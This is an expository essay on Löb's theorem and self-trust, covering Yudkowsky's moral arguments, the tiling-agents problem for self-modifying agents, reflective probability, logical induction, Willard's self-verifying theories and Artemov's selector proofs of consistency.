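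Yudkowsky concluded from this that people should be able to support each of their beliefs with a specific argument within some framework of rules, and never just with the fact that they believe it. He immediately asked why we should trust the framework, and did not claim that the theorem answers this. His own use of induction led him to endorse induction, and he had been unable to prove that doing so is inconsistent and suspected that it might be valid. He thought the distinction between trusting a fixed framework and trusting oneself would matter "even if Löb turns out not to apply directly".

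### How much of this is a theorem

Two claims here are theorems, namely that PA+1 is sound if PA is and that Self-PA is inconsistent. Yudkowsky goes further when he writes, "As soon as you start trusting yourself, you become unworthy of trust." This is too loose as a statement of Löb's theorem. Trusting oneself about something one has already proved does no harm, and trusting another system can also lead to inconsistency, as when we add to PA a reflection principle for the theory PA + ¬Con(PA). PA+1 is safe because PA is sound, and avoiding self-reference alone would not have been enough.

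The maxim is also stricter than the mathematics. I may remember checking a proof years ago but not how it went. If I now rely on the result, I cannot give the argument, only the fact that a method I trust once produced one. PA+1 allows this kind of reasoning, from "PA proves φ" to φ. So the comparison supports a milder rule, under which I may rely on having reached a conclusion if I have some reason, other than my own say-so, to trust the method I used.

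Applying the theorem itself to a person's moral views would require a fixed list of moral axioms and a mechanical way to check moral arguments. In a December 2012 post called "Morality Isn't Logical", Wei Dai, who wrote on the same site as Yudkowsky, objected that we have no such way to check them. He thought moral arguments were more like those of literary criticism than like mathematical proofs, which we can verify with great confidence. Massimo Pigliucci (2013), a philosopher outside the group, took up the debate in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, despite his low opinion of the site.

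Wei Dai's objection does not refute Yudkowsky's main point about ethics, because that point does not require the theorem as a premise. PA, PA+1 and Self-PA illustrate how three easily confused attitudes can have provably different consequences.

### "No License To Be Human"

Yudkowsky made the point about ethics the next day, in a post called "No License To Be Human". Suppose I pull a child off the train tracks and someone asks why. I can answer that it saved her life. That is a specific moral argument, and being moved by it is like accepting a particular proof in PA. I could also answer that humans value saving children. This is true, but it describes the reasoner, and Yudkowsky denied that it makes the rescue right. He wrote that he had a human moral framework, but he did not think that acting in a human way licensed anything.

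The two answers could support different actions if human values changed. If a drug in the water supply made everyone enjoy killing, "humans value this" would become a reason to kill, while "this saves her life" would still be a reason to rescue the child. Most of us, thinking about it now, would say that the drug had made people worse and had not made killing right. The example doesn't depend on Löb's theorem or any other formal logic.

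But what humans value can still be evidence. If thoughtful people who have studied a practice agree that it is cruel, I have reason to think there is a good argument against it, even before I hear the argument. As in PA+1, I would be trusting a method I can describe and have grounds to think reliable. Yudkowsky's claim is about what makes an act right, so we can still learn from other people which acts are right.

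### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (10 August 2008) gives a reason to doubt that surviving reflection can make a standard right where being human does not. In it, a species' only passion is sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They accept heaps of 23 and 29, but cannot say what makes a heap correct. Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct. Over the centuries educated opinion turned against him, and his admirers' heaps were taken down. Much later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

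Readers soon see that the correct heaps are the prime ones. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103. The Pebblesorters have never noticed this pattern, but their arguments reflect it. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, wrongly conclude from the long history of disagreement that no heap is really incorrect and that opinion merely drifts. The Pebblesorters' question has a definite answer, and they have come closer to it.

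Yet nobody reading the story feels any need to build a heap of 13 pebbles. The Pebblesorters could reflect for another million years, remove every inconsistency from their opinions and work out the theory of primes. Their standard would then be perfectly coherent, but it would still give us no reason to let a child die for a heap. If coherence after reflection were enough to make a standard morally right, theirs would be right. The beings who reason backwards about the future raise the same problem for coherence in factual beliefs. In logic, too, a theory can be consistent and still have false theorems.

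The Pebblesorters also plan to build artificial minds. Most of them see no danger, because they think any mind clever enough to be a threat would immediately see that a heap of 8 is wrong. Such a mind could easily discover that the Pebblesorters care about primes, but knowing this would not make it care about primes too.

The Pebblesorters' obsession is harmless, so it is easy to say that they simply value something else. Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" is more disturbing. Its aliens eat their own conscious, suffering children, and their word for "good" translates as "to eat children". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed the story in his 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", emphasizes that the aliens endorse this practice on reflection and kept it when they could have changed it.

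### Relativism under another name

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had ended up a relativist. One told him that calling human values "human-right" added nothing to their credibility, and that he should admit he had a preference like anyone else.

His reply depends on what the word "right" refers to. If the Pebblesorters took a drug that made them love heaps of 8, then 8 would still not be prime. They had been looking for prime heaps, and whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what they love. Similarly, Yudkowsky uses "right" to refer to a particular framework of moral arguments and values, including the value of saving lives, rather than to whatever the speaker's species favours. On this view, the child-eating aliens are doing something wrong that they call by another word, not something that is "right for them". A relativist who holds that each society's standards determine what is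 right for it has to disagree.

Critics can answer that the aliens could say the same in return, granting that humans do what humans call right but adding that this isn't what the aliens mean by "good". Yudkowsky accepts that no neutral argument would bring both sides together, and thinks this is no more worrying in ethics than in arithmetic. The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than he needs, because humans and Pebblesorters can agree completely about which numbers are prime, and a species that got its sums wrong would build bridges that fell down. The aliens need not make any mistake that would show up in this way. So Yudkowsky can fairly deny being a relativist in the ordinary sense, but his view implies that some disputes about how to live would continue even if everyone knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly.

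Löb's theorem can't break the deadlock, because it would limit a formal theory of correct heaps just as it limits one of human duties.

### Whether moral reflection has one destination

Readers also questioned the assumption in Yudkowsky's reply that there is a fairly definite framework for "right" to refer to. People use their current values to judge moral arguments, and they revise those values when they hear the arguments. If one set of experiences would turn my present standards into A, and a different set would turn them into B, then going through both might leave me with different standards depending on which came first.

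One reader answered that such an effect would be an error that I could correct like any other. But to correct it, I would need a standard that favors one order over the other, and the standards I started with may not include such a standard.

The theorems of PA do not depend on the order in which anyone finds the proofs. But if a theory neither proves nor refutes φ, we can consistently add either φ or "not φ", though not both. Suppose a woman adopts every new moral principle she encounters that is consistent with those she already holds. If her principles leave open whether eating meat is wrong, her final view may depend on whether she met a vegetarian or a butcher first. Moral reflection is at least as much like adding axioms as like deriving theorems, and to that extent PA is a poor model for it.

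Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed there would be a single outcome. His proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", was to build an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It would act only where these wishes agreed, and keep acceptable options open where they did not. He admitted that there would be a real dilemma if large parts of humanity were already heading toward different outcomes.

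Carlsmith explores the difficulties this admission raises. Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose values differed even slightly from ours could produce a future we would find worthless. In "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith points out that other people's values may also differ from mine after full reflection, so the same reasoning seems to give me grounds to fear them, and even to distrust my later self, who will have heard other arguments. In "On attunement", which cites *Created Already In Motion*, he questions the idea that a mind brings its values with it and gets only facts from the world. He describes a kind of receptiveness through which people seem to discover that something matters. If he is right, a person's present standards and all the arguments she will ever hear may not be enough to determine where her reflection will lead.

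## 2013 to 2026: agents that must prove a universal claim about their successors

Yudkowsky expected machines to one day rewrite their own programs, and he wanted to know how such a machine could make sure that every later version still pursued the original goal. In 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem blocks the most obvious method.

### The successor problem

Suppose a computer controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the town below dry. It reasons in a theory T, which contains PA and a description of the dam. It takes an action only after proving in T that the town will stay dry if it does. The computer now considers building a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The rule also applies to building the successor, so the computer must first prove in T that the town will stay dry if it builds one.

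The controller can't check each of the successor's acts in advance, because if it could work them all out, it would not need a faster successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean Principle.

So the controller needs a universal claim. Let φ(n) be "if the successor performs act n, the town stays dry". The controller would like to prove φ(n) for every n as follows:

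1. The successor performs act n only if T proves φ(n). The controller can verify this by reading the successor's program.
2. If T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true.
3. So if the successor performs act n, the town stays dry.

Step 2 is a reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for a particular act only if T also proves φ(n) for that act. If T proved step 2 for every act, it would therefore prove φ(n) for every act, including opening all the gates during a flood. The successor's rule would then permit the successor to open them.

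The successor may still be safe. If T is sound, everything the successor does will keep the town dry, and an engineer who believes T is sound can see this. The controller cannot use the engineer's argument because it may act only on proofs in T.

The controller can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, if its own theory includes three layers of reflection, it can prove step 2 for a theory with two. That successor can build one with a single layer, and so on. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, describes this as a loss of mathematical strength with each generation. Even if the first theory has infinitely many layers and the next has a million, the chain must end, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Every controller in the chain has the same goal, but later ones can prove fewer acts safe, so they may leave a gate shut when they ought to open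 it.

An agent "tiles" if it can pass its properties from one version to the next, as a tile repeats across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the name "Löbian obstacle" for an agent's inability to establish by proof the trust this requires.

### Weaver's paradoxes

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver found that the obstacle also affects machines that never build an independent successor. He describes four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a machine reasons in a theory S and may perform an action only after proving a sentence A.

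- An assistant that also reasons in S reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable in S but cannot infer A, so it has to get the proof and check every line.
- The machine has a short proof that A is provable, but any proof of A itself is astronomically long. It can't act, although it knows how the long calculation would end.
- A has the form "for every n, B(n)". The machine proves that each B(n) is provable, but it cannot prove A.
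- The machine proves "A is true or A is provable". Either half seems a good enough reason to act, but the machine may be unable to prove either one separately.

A simple repair is to let the machine act when it has proved that A is provable. This helps with the assistant and the very long proof, but not with the other two cases. Telling the machine to ignore the words "is provable" would be worse, because PA proves "if Con(PA) is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable". Without those words, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

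Weaver instead adds a predicate "assertible" for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms let us infer "A is assertible" from A. If every B(n) is assertible, then so is "for every n, B(n)". All the theory's axioms are assertible, and so is whatever follows from assertible sentences by modus ponens. He leaves out the principle that whatever is assertible is true, and he does not assume "A or not-A" for sentences about assertibility.

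The first omission avoids a variant of the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, which contradicts L, so the theory proves not-L. If the theory also had the principle that assertible sentences are true, it could infer from not-L that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and so would be inconsistent.

Without that principle, the enlarged theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible, by induction on the lines of a proof. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent. Weaver shows that if S is sound, the enlarged theory proves no false arithmetical sentence and never proves that a false one is assertible. Consistency of S is not enough, because if S is PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA), the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

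Finally, Weaver changes the machine's instructions so that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This resolves all four cases. For example, the machine can infer that A is assertible from "A is true or A is provable", so it may act. But the machine still has no proof that assertible sentences are true. Its designers have decided that it may act as if they were, and they need their own reasons for thinking that S is sound.

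### Why delegation is harder

The new instructions do not solve the dam controller's problem. The controller can now prove "if I build the successor, then it is assertible that the town stays dry". To act, it needs "it is assertible that, if I build the successor, the town stays dry", and Weaver's axioms don't allow moving "it is assertible that" to the front of a conditional.

We could relax the controller's rule so that it accepts a proof that it is assertible that the town stays dry. But if the successor has the relaxed rule too, the controller can prove only that it is assertible that it is assertible that the town stays dry. Each agent therefore needs a rule that allows one more layer of "it is assertible that" than its successor's.

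Weaver therefore gives the first agent κ₁ layers, the second κ₂, and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever. But ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite number of them, so adding the whole list produces no contradiction. Only structures with non-standard numbers satisfy all the equations.

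Weaver admits that this solution is "nonstandard" and doubts that the problem, as it stands, has a standard one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed two endless sequences of agents in which no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength, and he considers both similarly nonstandard. An endless sequence also risks what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, in which each controller satisfies its rule by building the next one and none ever moves a gate.

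Weaver also mentions a simpler option, in which the second machine proves theorems and reports them to the controller, but only the controller operates the gates. A machine that rewrites its own program could similarly leave some parts of it off limits. This reduces delegation to the case of the assistant, which his changed instructions do solve.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

In March 2013 Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, and three co-authors, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, released a draft that replaced proof with probability. Yudkowsky's research organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Under that theorem, arithmetic can't define its own truth predicate, but perhaps a theory could consistently contain a predicate for its own probabilities.

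Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to φ, where φ may itself mention P. Exact self-knowledge is impossible, as we can see from an example of Yudkowsky's:

You assign this sentence a probability of less than 30 percent.

Suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives the sentence less than 30 percent, it is certain of that, so it is certain that the sentence is true and gives it 100 percent. If it gives the sentence 30 percent or more, it is certain that the sentence is false and gives it 0 percent.

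Christiano's reflection principle asks for slightly less:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent can then know each of its probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not always exactly. It gives the sentence a probability of 30 percent and is certain that this figure lies between 29.99 and 30.01 percent. It is unsure only whether the figure is just under 30 percent, and it gives that possibility a probability of 30 percent as well, which is consistent because the sentence is true exactly in that case. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences has this property and obeys the usual laws of probability.

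It follows that if the agent assigns any positive probability to the claim that a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then that claim is true. This is a limited form of trust, the probabilistic counterpart of "whatever I believe is true".

A drawback of the approximation is that it makes the agent certain that the numbers it reasons about are not just the ordinary ones. In every structure in which the 30 percent sentence is true, P assigns it less than 30 percent, but the shortfall is smaller than 1/10, 1/100 and every other ordinary fraction. Only structures with non-standard numbers contain a gap that small. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves more generally that an assignment of this kind gives all its probability to such structures.

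The agent also cannot believe that it obeys the reflection principle, even though it does. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, it must give probability zero to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy a version of the principle. Researchers had hoped that an agent could give this claim some small probability and then gain more self-trust by conditioning on it.

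Philosophers have met similar restrictions. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) connects them with the knower paradox of Kaplan and Montague.

Coherent self-knowledge does not guarantee sensible choices either. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has a probability below 10 percent". One option is worth 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, and another is always worth 5. The sentence gets a probability of 10 percent, so the risky option seems to have an expected value of 9. But Christiano's conditions allow an agent that is sure it will take the 5 to believe that the sentence would probably be true if it took the risky option.

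Yudkowsky warned that the obstacle remained. The theorem showed that suitable probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them, and nobody had shown how an agent could use them to approve a successor.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI found a way to compute probabilities that have a kind of self-trust. In "Logical Induction", they imagined a market in which people trade shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent.

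A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who violates them a set of bets that she would accept and be sure to lose money on. But as Demski and colleagues point out, the argument assumes that the bookmaker knows all the logical consequences of the bettor's beliefs, which the bettor herself does not know. Garrabrant's group treated probabilities as prices and required only that no trader with a reasonably fast method of choosing trades can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. The group gave an algorithm that produces such prices, although it is far too slow to use.

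Suppose the market trades sentences about a consistent theory T. On day n, consider the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in T has fewer than 10ⁿ symbols". Its price tends to $1 as n grows, even though nobody could check that many possible proofs in a day. If the price kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time. T eventually proves each of these sentences, so every share would pay out and the trader's profits would grow without limit. The result also holds for any computable bound, however fast it grows.

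By contrast, if T neither proves nor refutes Con(T), the price of Con(T) settles strictly between 0 and $1. Suppose it fell toward 0. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on. However many shares she bought, she would spend less than $1 in total, and since T never refutes Con(T), it would remain possible that they all pay. The rule against exploitation excludes this. If the price rose toward $1, a trader could exploit it in the same way by selling shares. The prices of the bounded consistency statements in the sequence therefore approach $1, while the price of the universal statement settles below $1. How far below depends on the details of the algorithm.

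The market also comes to trust its later prices, in the sense that today's probability of a sentence, given that its price will exceed 90 cents next year, is roughly 90 percent or more. The error shrinks to zero along any list of sentences that a computer can generate quickly. We have to blur the 90-cent threshold slightly, for the same reason that Christiano's agent could not know its probabilities exactly.

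This is a general form of self-trust that Löb's theorem does not rule out. It is an expectation about later opinions, not a guarantee that they are all correct, and it holds only in the long run. If a moral theory leaves open whether eating meat is wrong, no proof will ever settle bets on that question. Self-trust would still apply to the market's future price for "eating meat is wrong", but that price would give us no information about whether eating meat is wrong.

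In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed that "heuristic estimators" might be able to trust themselves. These procedures estimate a quantity from the arguments found so far and treat facts as independent until somebody finds a connection. For example, we can estimate the chance that a hundred consecutive nines start at a given place in the decimals of π as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, without a proof about that place. Trusting such an estimator would mean expecting its errors to show no pattern that we could already correct, which is weaker than believing that every estimate is right. But they had no estimator with all the properties they wanted, so the idea that one could trust itself is so far only a suggestion.

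### Agents that compare expected values

Markets and estimators produce estimates, but an agent that builds a successor must also choose an action. Demski and colleagues dropped the requirement that an agent prove its goal will be achieved. Their agents instead choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second.

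They use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Paying after you see heads only loses you $10, but before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. An agent that would refuse after seeing heads therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss, while an updateless agent has no such reason because it would already pay.

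If an agent chooses its whole plan for every situation at once, it is easy to show that it gains nothing from modifying itself, provided the world rewards it only for what it does and not for how it decides. But this shows little about trust, because such an agent makes only one decision. The more interesting theorem is about an agent that makes each decision separately. Suppose that in the morning it could force itself to perform a particular act in the evening. The argument runs roughly as follows:

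1. Forcing the evening act is worth exactly as much as merely pretending to do so and then performing that act anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a morning act and an evening act.
3. The agent expects its own evening choice to do as well as the evening part of that combination.
4. It knows that it will choose in the evening by its usual rule, though not which act the rule will select.
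5. So forcing the evening act is worth no more than the best morning act that leaves the agent as it is.

The agent only has to conclude that interfering with its later acts would not improve the outcome on average, not prove that every later act will serve its goal. Löb's theorem does not limit this conclusion, but the argument relies on the strong assumptions that each modification changes only one later act and does not trigger further modifications.

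The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also have to assume that the agent's separate decisions are coordinated. Suppose an agent will choose between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will choose red, even though choosing green twice would pay more, so it would have a good reason to modify itself.

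The paper describes its proofs as sketches. The agent also needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, so the paper suggests that working within Christiano's framework would improve the result, although that framework is uncomputable. Logical induction is computable, but the probabilities it assigns early on can be almost arbitrary, which is a drawback for an agent that bases all its decisions on its earliest probabilities.

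*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript on a personal website, claims to weaken step 3. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by a small amount, modifying itself looks better by at most that amount, and the average error tends to zero as the agent learns. The manuscript does not seem to have been peer reviewed, and the result needs extra conditions, such as independence between the agent's choices in different situations. The average error can also tend to zero while large errors continue at longer and longer intervals. Such errors might be acceptable for an agent that sorts mail, but a single one by the dam controller could flood the town.

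None of these results depends on what the agent values. They apply equally to an agent that wants the town flooded, and they give it no reason to change that goal.

### Whether to demand a proof

People go to university, change their political views or stop drinking without first proving that all their later judgments will be good. Engineers replace the software of real dams after testing it. To many people, an agent that won't build a successor without a proof seems like an artificial creation of logicians, and its difficulties seem irrelevant to real machines.

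The objection is partly right. A proof about the dam is only as reliable as the description of the dam it assumes. If that description leaves out a crack in the wall, the successor can follow its rule perfectly and still flood the town. Much of the danger in replacing one controller with another comes from such mistakes, and a proof that T is sound arithmetic would not remove them.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that a person goes through only a few large changes in a lifetime, while a machine might revise itself a billion times. If each revision had an independent 0.1 percent chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand revisions. Tests can't easily show that the risk per revision is low enough for the goal to survive a billion. This reply is weaker if later versions can notice and repair earlier mistakes, but a version whose goal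 has changed may not regard the change as a mistake.

The proof-based agent is also a simplified model. Demski and colleagues say they begin with abstract rationality because it is the easiest case, and that their theorems are a long way from giving practical advice. Yudkowsky thought a rational agent ought to be able to reflect on itself somehow, which gave his group hope that a solution existed. On this view, the problem is worth studying because people revise themselves easily, and they seem to rely on some kind of self-trust that nobody has described precisely. That self-trust may not be reliable. Someone who joins a violent movement also trusts her future judgments, and she may see nothing to regret once she has made them.

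## 2001 to 2026: systems said to prove their own consistency

The second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem apply to every consistent formal system that contains PA. Some logicians have nevertheless described systems that they say prove their own consistency. Dan Willard, an American computer scientist, used a weaker arithmetic than PA. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, kept PA and disputed what Gödel's theorem means.

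### Willard's self-verifying theories

In 2001 Willard published a paper about consistent theories that have their own consistency as an axiom. The axiom states that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including itself. He built it with a fixed point, the same method that produces the sentence Φ that makes PA + Φ inconsistent.

Willard's theories avoid the contradiction because they prove less about large numbers. Their language has signs for operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than their inputs. It expresses multiplication only as a relation, "x times y is z". The theories can prove that 3 times 4 is 12, but not that every pair of numbers has a product.

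The usual proof of Gödel's theorem needs such products. To establish the derivability condition D2, a theory has to prove that any two proofs can be joined. If texts are coded as decimal numbers, joining text 123 to text 456 gives text 123456, which is roughly as large as the product of the two numbers. A theory that cannot prove that products exist therefore cannot prove in this way that the joined text exists.

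For ordinary proofs this is not enough, because Robert Solovay found an argument that needs only the claim that every number has a successor. Willard could therefore either give up that claim as well or let the axiom refer to "tableau" proofs, which break sentences down into their parts and do not use modus ponens. With tableau proofs, the theory can still prove that any two numbers have a sum.

A moral theory built on Willard's arithmetic could include an axiom stating that the theory itself is consistent. Adding such an axiom to a moral theory containing PA would make that theory inconsistent. But anyone who doubted the consistency of the theory built on Willard's arithmetic would learn nothing from the axiom. To show that the axiom doesn't make his theories inconsistent, Willard needed ordinary mathematics, which is much stronger than they are.

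### A proof for each derivation

Artemov's *The Provability of Consistency* (2020), first circulated in 2019, claims that PA can prove its own consistency. He revised the argument in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), which a journal published in 2025, and surveyed the work that followed in *Provability of Consistency* (2026).

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the sentence Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. He takes consistency to be a series of claims, one for each number n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. This fits Hilbert's idea that a finitary general statement asserts something only when someone supplies a numeral.

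To prove such a series, Artemov asks for a selector proof, which has two parts:

- The selector is a computable procedure that, for each number n, produces a proof of claim n.
- The verifier is a single ordinary proof that the procedure always works.

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi suggested a simple example in 2021. His theory U starts with PA and adds Con(PA), then the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on without end. Any derivation in U uses only finitely many of these axioms, so it belongs to one of the earlier theories. U has that theory's consistency as an axiom, so U proves that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Vardi asked what was wrong with this as a proof, in U, that U is consistent. Artemov answered that it is a perfectly good selector proof, although by Gödel's theorem U does not prove Con(U).

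Artemov argues that mathematicians already rely on such proofs. One example is complete induction, the principle that if a number satisfies F whenever all smaller numbers do, then every number satisfies F. PA proves this for each formula F, and a simple recipe produces the proof, but no single sentence of PA covers all formulas. Artemov thinks that if we still count complete induction as provable in PA, we should count consistency as provable too. Unlike complete induction, though, consistency seems to be expressed by a single sentence, Con(PA), so Artemov also has to show that this sentence expresses something else.

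### The construction for PA

PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, so it cannot prove its consistency by showing that all its theorems are true. But a single derivation contains only finitely many formulas, so one of PA's truth definitions for sentences of limited complexity is enough for it. Given a derivation D, the selector works as follows:

1. Find a number n such that every formula in D has at most n alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is".
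2. Write down Trₙ, the formula that defines truth up to that level.
3. Go through D line by line. PA proves that each axiom in D satisfies Trₙ and that the rules of inference preserve this property, so it proves that every line of D satisfies Trₙ.
4. PA also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ.
5. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

The simplest truth definition is enough for a derivation that only adds and multiplies particular numbers. If D uses induction on a formula with ten alternating blocks of quantifiers, the selector needs a more complex truth definition, and proving step 3 in PA requires induction on more complex formulas.

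A computer can carry out these steps for any derivation, and PA can prove that they always succeed. Assuming PA is consistent, we can list what it proves and what it does not. Here s(x) is the proof that the selector produces for the number x.

| Statement | Provable in PA? |
|---|---|
| "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", for each particular number n | Yes |
| "For every x, s(x) is a proof in PA that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" | Yes |
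| "For every x, if PA proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, then x does not" | No |
| "For every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", which is Con(PA) | No |

The second and third statements together imply the fourth. The third is a case of uniform reflection, and PA can prove only its instances for particular proofs. For any given numbers m and n, PA proves that if m codes a proof of F(n), then F(n). We can therefore use the selector's results one at a time, and accepting selector proofs adds no new theorems to PA.

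We can check that any one derivation does not end in 0 = 1 by reading its last line, but Hilbert wanted to show this for all derivations using elementary methods. Gadsby notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) that a weak arithmetic is enough to verify Artemov's selector. But the proofs the selector produces use PA's induction for formulas of every complexity, which Hilbert's opponents doubted. Artemov replies that his result concerns what PA can prove, regardless of which methods count as finitary.

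### Whether Con(PA) is too strong

Artemov argues that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. Con(PA) fails only in structures where a non-standard number "codes" a proof of 0 = 1, and no real derivation has a non-standard code. He therefore calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from Gödel's theorem that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Members of the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list debated this in March and April 2019. The mathematician Timothy Chow replied in *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019) that logicians had long known results of this kind, such as PA's ability to prove the consistency of arbitrarily large parts of itself, and that he saw no new philosophical insight.

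Artemov answered that people who apply Gödel's theorem to real derivations make the mistake of accepting the wrong kind of witness. He compared it to arguing that we cannot prove that no real number satisfies x² + 1 = 0, because the imaginary number i satisfies it.

Chow (2019) replied in a second message, headed *Forward*, with the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Nobody then knew whether it had a solution in integers. If it had none but PA could not prove this, some structure with non-standard numbers would contain a solution. By Artemov's reasoning, the sentence "this equation has no solution" would then be too strong to express what number theorists mean by it. The same would be true of almost any universal sentence of arithmetic. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution a few months later, but the argument also applies to other unsolved equations.

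Chow's objection is convincing. Non-standard numbers help explain why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but they do not change what Con(PA) means when we use it to talk about the ordinary numbers. Artemov agrees that, for the ordinary numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when every claim in his series is true.

Chow and Artemov did agree that Gödel's theorem, which is about the provability of a particular sentence, doesn't by itself rule out every kind of consistency proof in PA. To rule them all out, we must also assume that any such proof would yield a proof of Con(PA).

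### A selector that works for inconsistent theories

In *Provability of Consistency*, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck (2019) at first raised a different objection, that the argument gives only a pattern for proofs because it uses a different truth definition for each level. PA has no formula Trₙ in which n is a variable. But PA can represent the code of Trₙ for each n, which is enough for the verifier.

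Heck soon accepted that PA proves that it can prove, for every n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Artemov 2019) quotes in full a message in which Heck called a theory "Artemov consistent" if it can prove this about every number. Heck granted that it is a real achievement for PA to prove that it can prove every case of something. For example, every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, so PA proves each case by calculation, but this gives us no reason to think PA proves that it can prove every case.

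Heck then showed that Artemov consistency is very easy to prove. Let T be any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, and let n be any number.

- If T is consistent, then n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and T can confirm this by calculation.
- If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

So T proves it in either case. A fragment of PA can carry out this reasoning for every such theory, even PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom.

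Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him, because his paper introduced this notion only to contrast it with his real proposal. In the same thread, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) answered that the paper's only objection to the notion was that the argument assumes PA is sound.

The difficulty remains even if an explicit selector is required. *Serial Properties* describes a selector that checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If x does not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector uses explosion to extend that proof into a proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves that this procedure always succeeds, so the procedure meets the definition of a selector proof.

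The same trick works for moral theories. Suppose a theory contains PA and the axiom "no massacre is permissible". Given any derivation in the theory, it can prove that the derivation does not end in "this massacre is permissible". It proves this by calculation, unless the derivation does end that way, in which case the theory is inconsistent and can prove anything. The theory can also prove that this method always works. But a theory that contradicts itself about massacres can prove all this too, so the result gives us no reason to trust either theory.

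### Testing Artemov's answer

Artemov agrees that the explosion selector does not prove consistency. In his view, a consistency proof must begin with a "contentual" argument, which is ordinary mathematical reasoning about what the statements mean. Formalizing the argument then only confirms that it uses nothing beyond PA. He thinks the selector based on truth definitions meets this requirement because it comes from a sound argument that PA's derivations contain only truths.

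He adds that his critics rely on informal judgments too. PA proves that it is consistent in Rosser's sense, and it proves the sentence Feferman constructed in 1960. We reject these as consistency proofs because we judge that the sentences proved do not express consistency in the right way. This is a fair reply, since we cannot learn from a formal system what its sentences mean.

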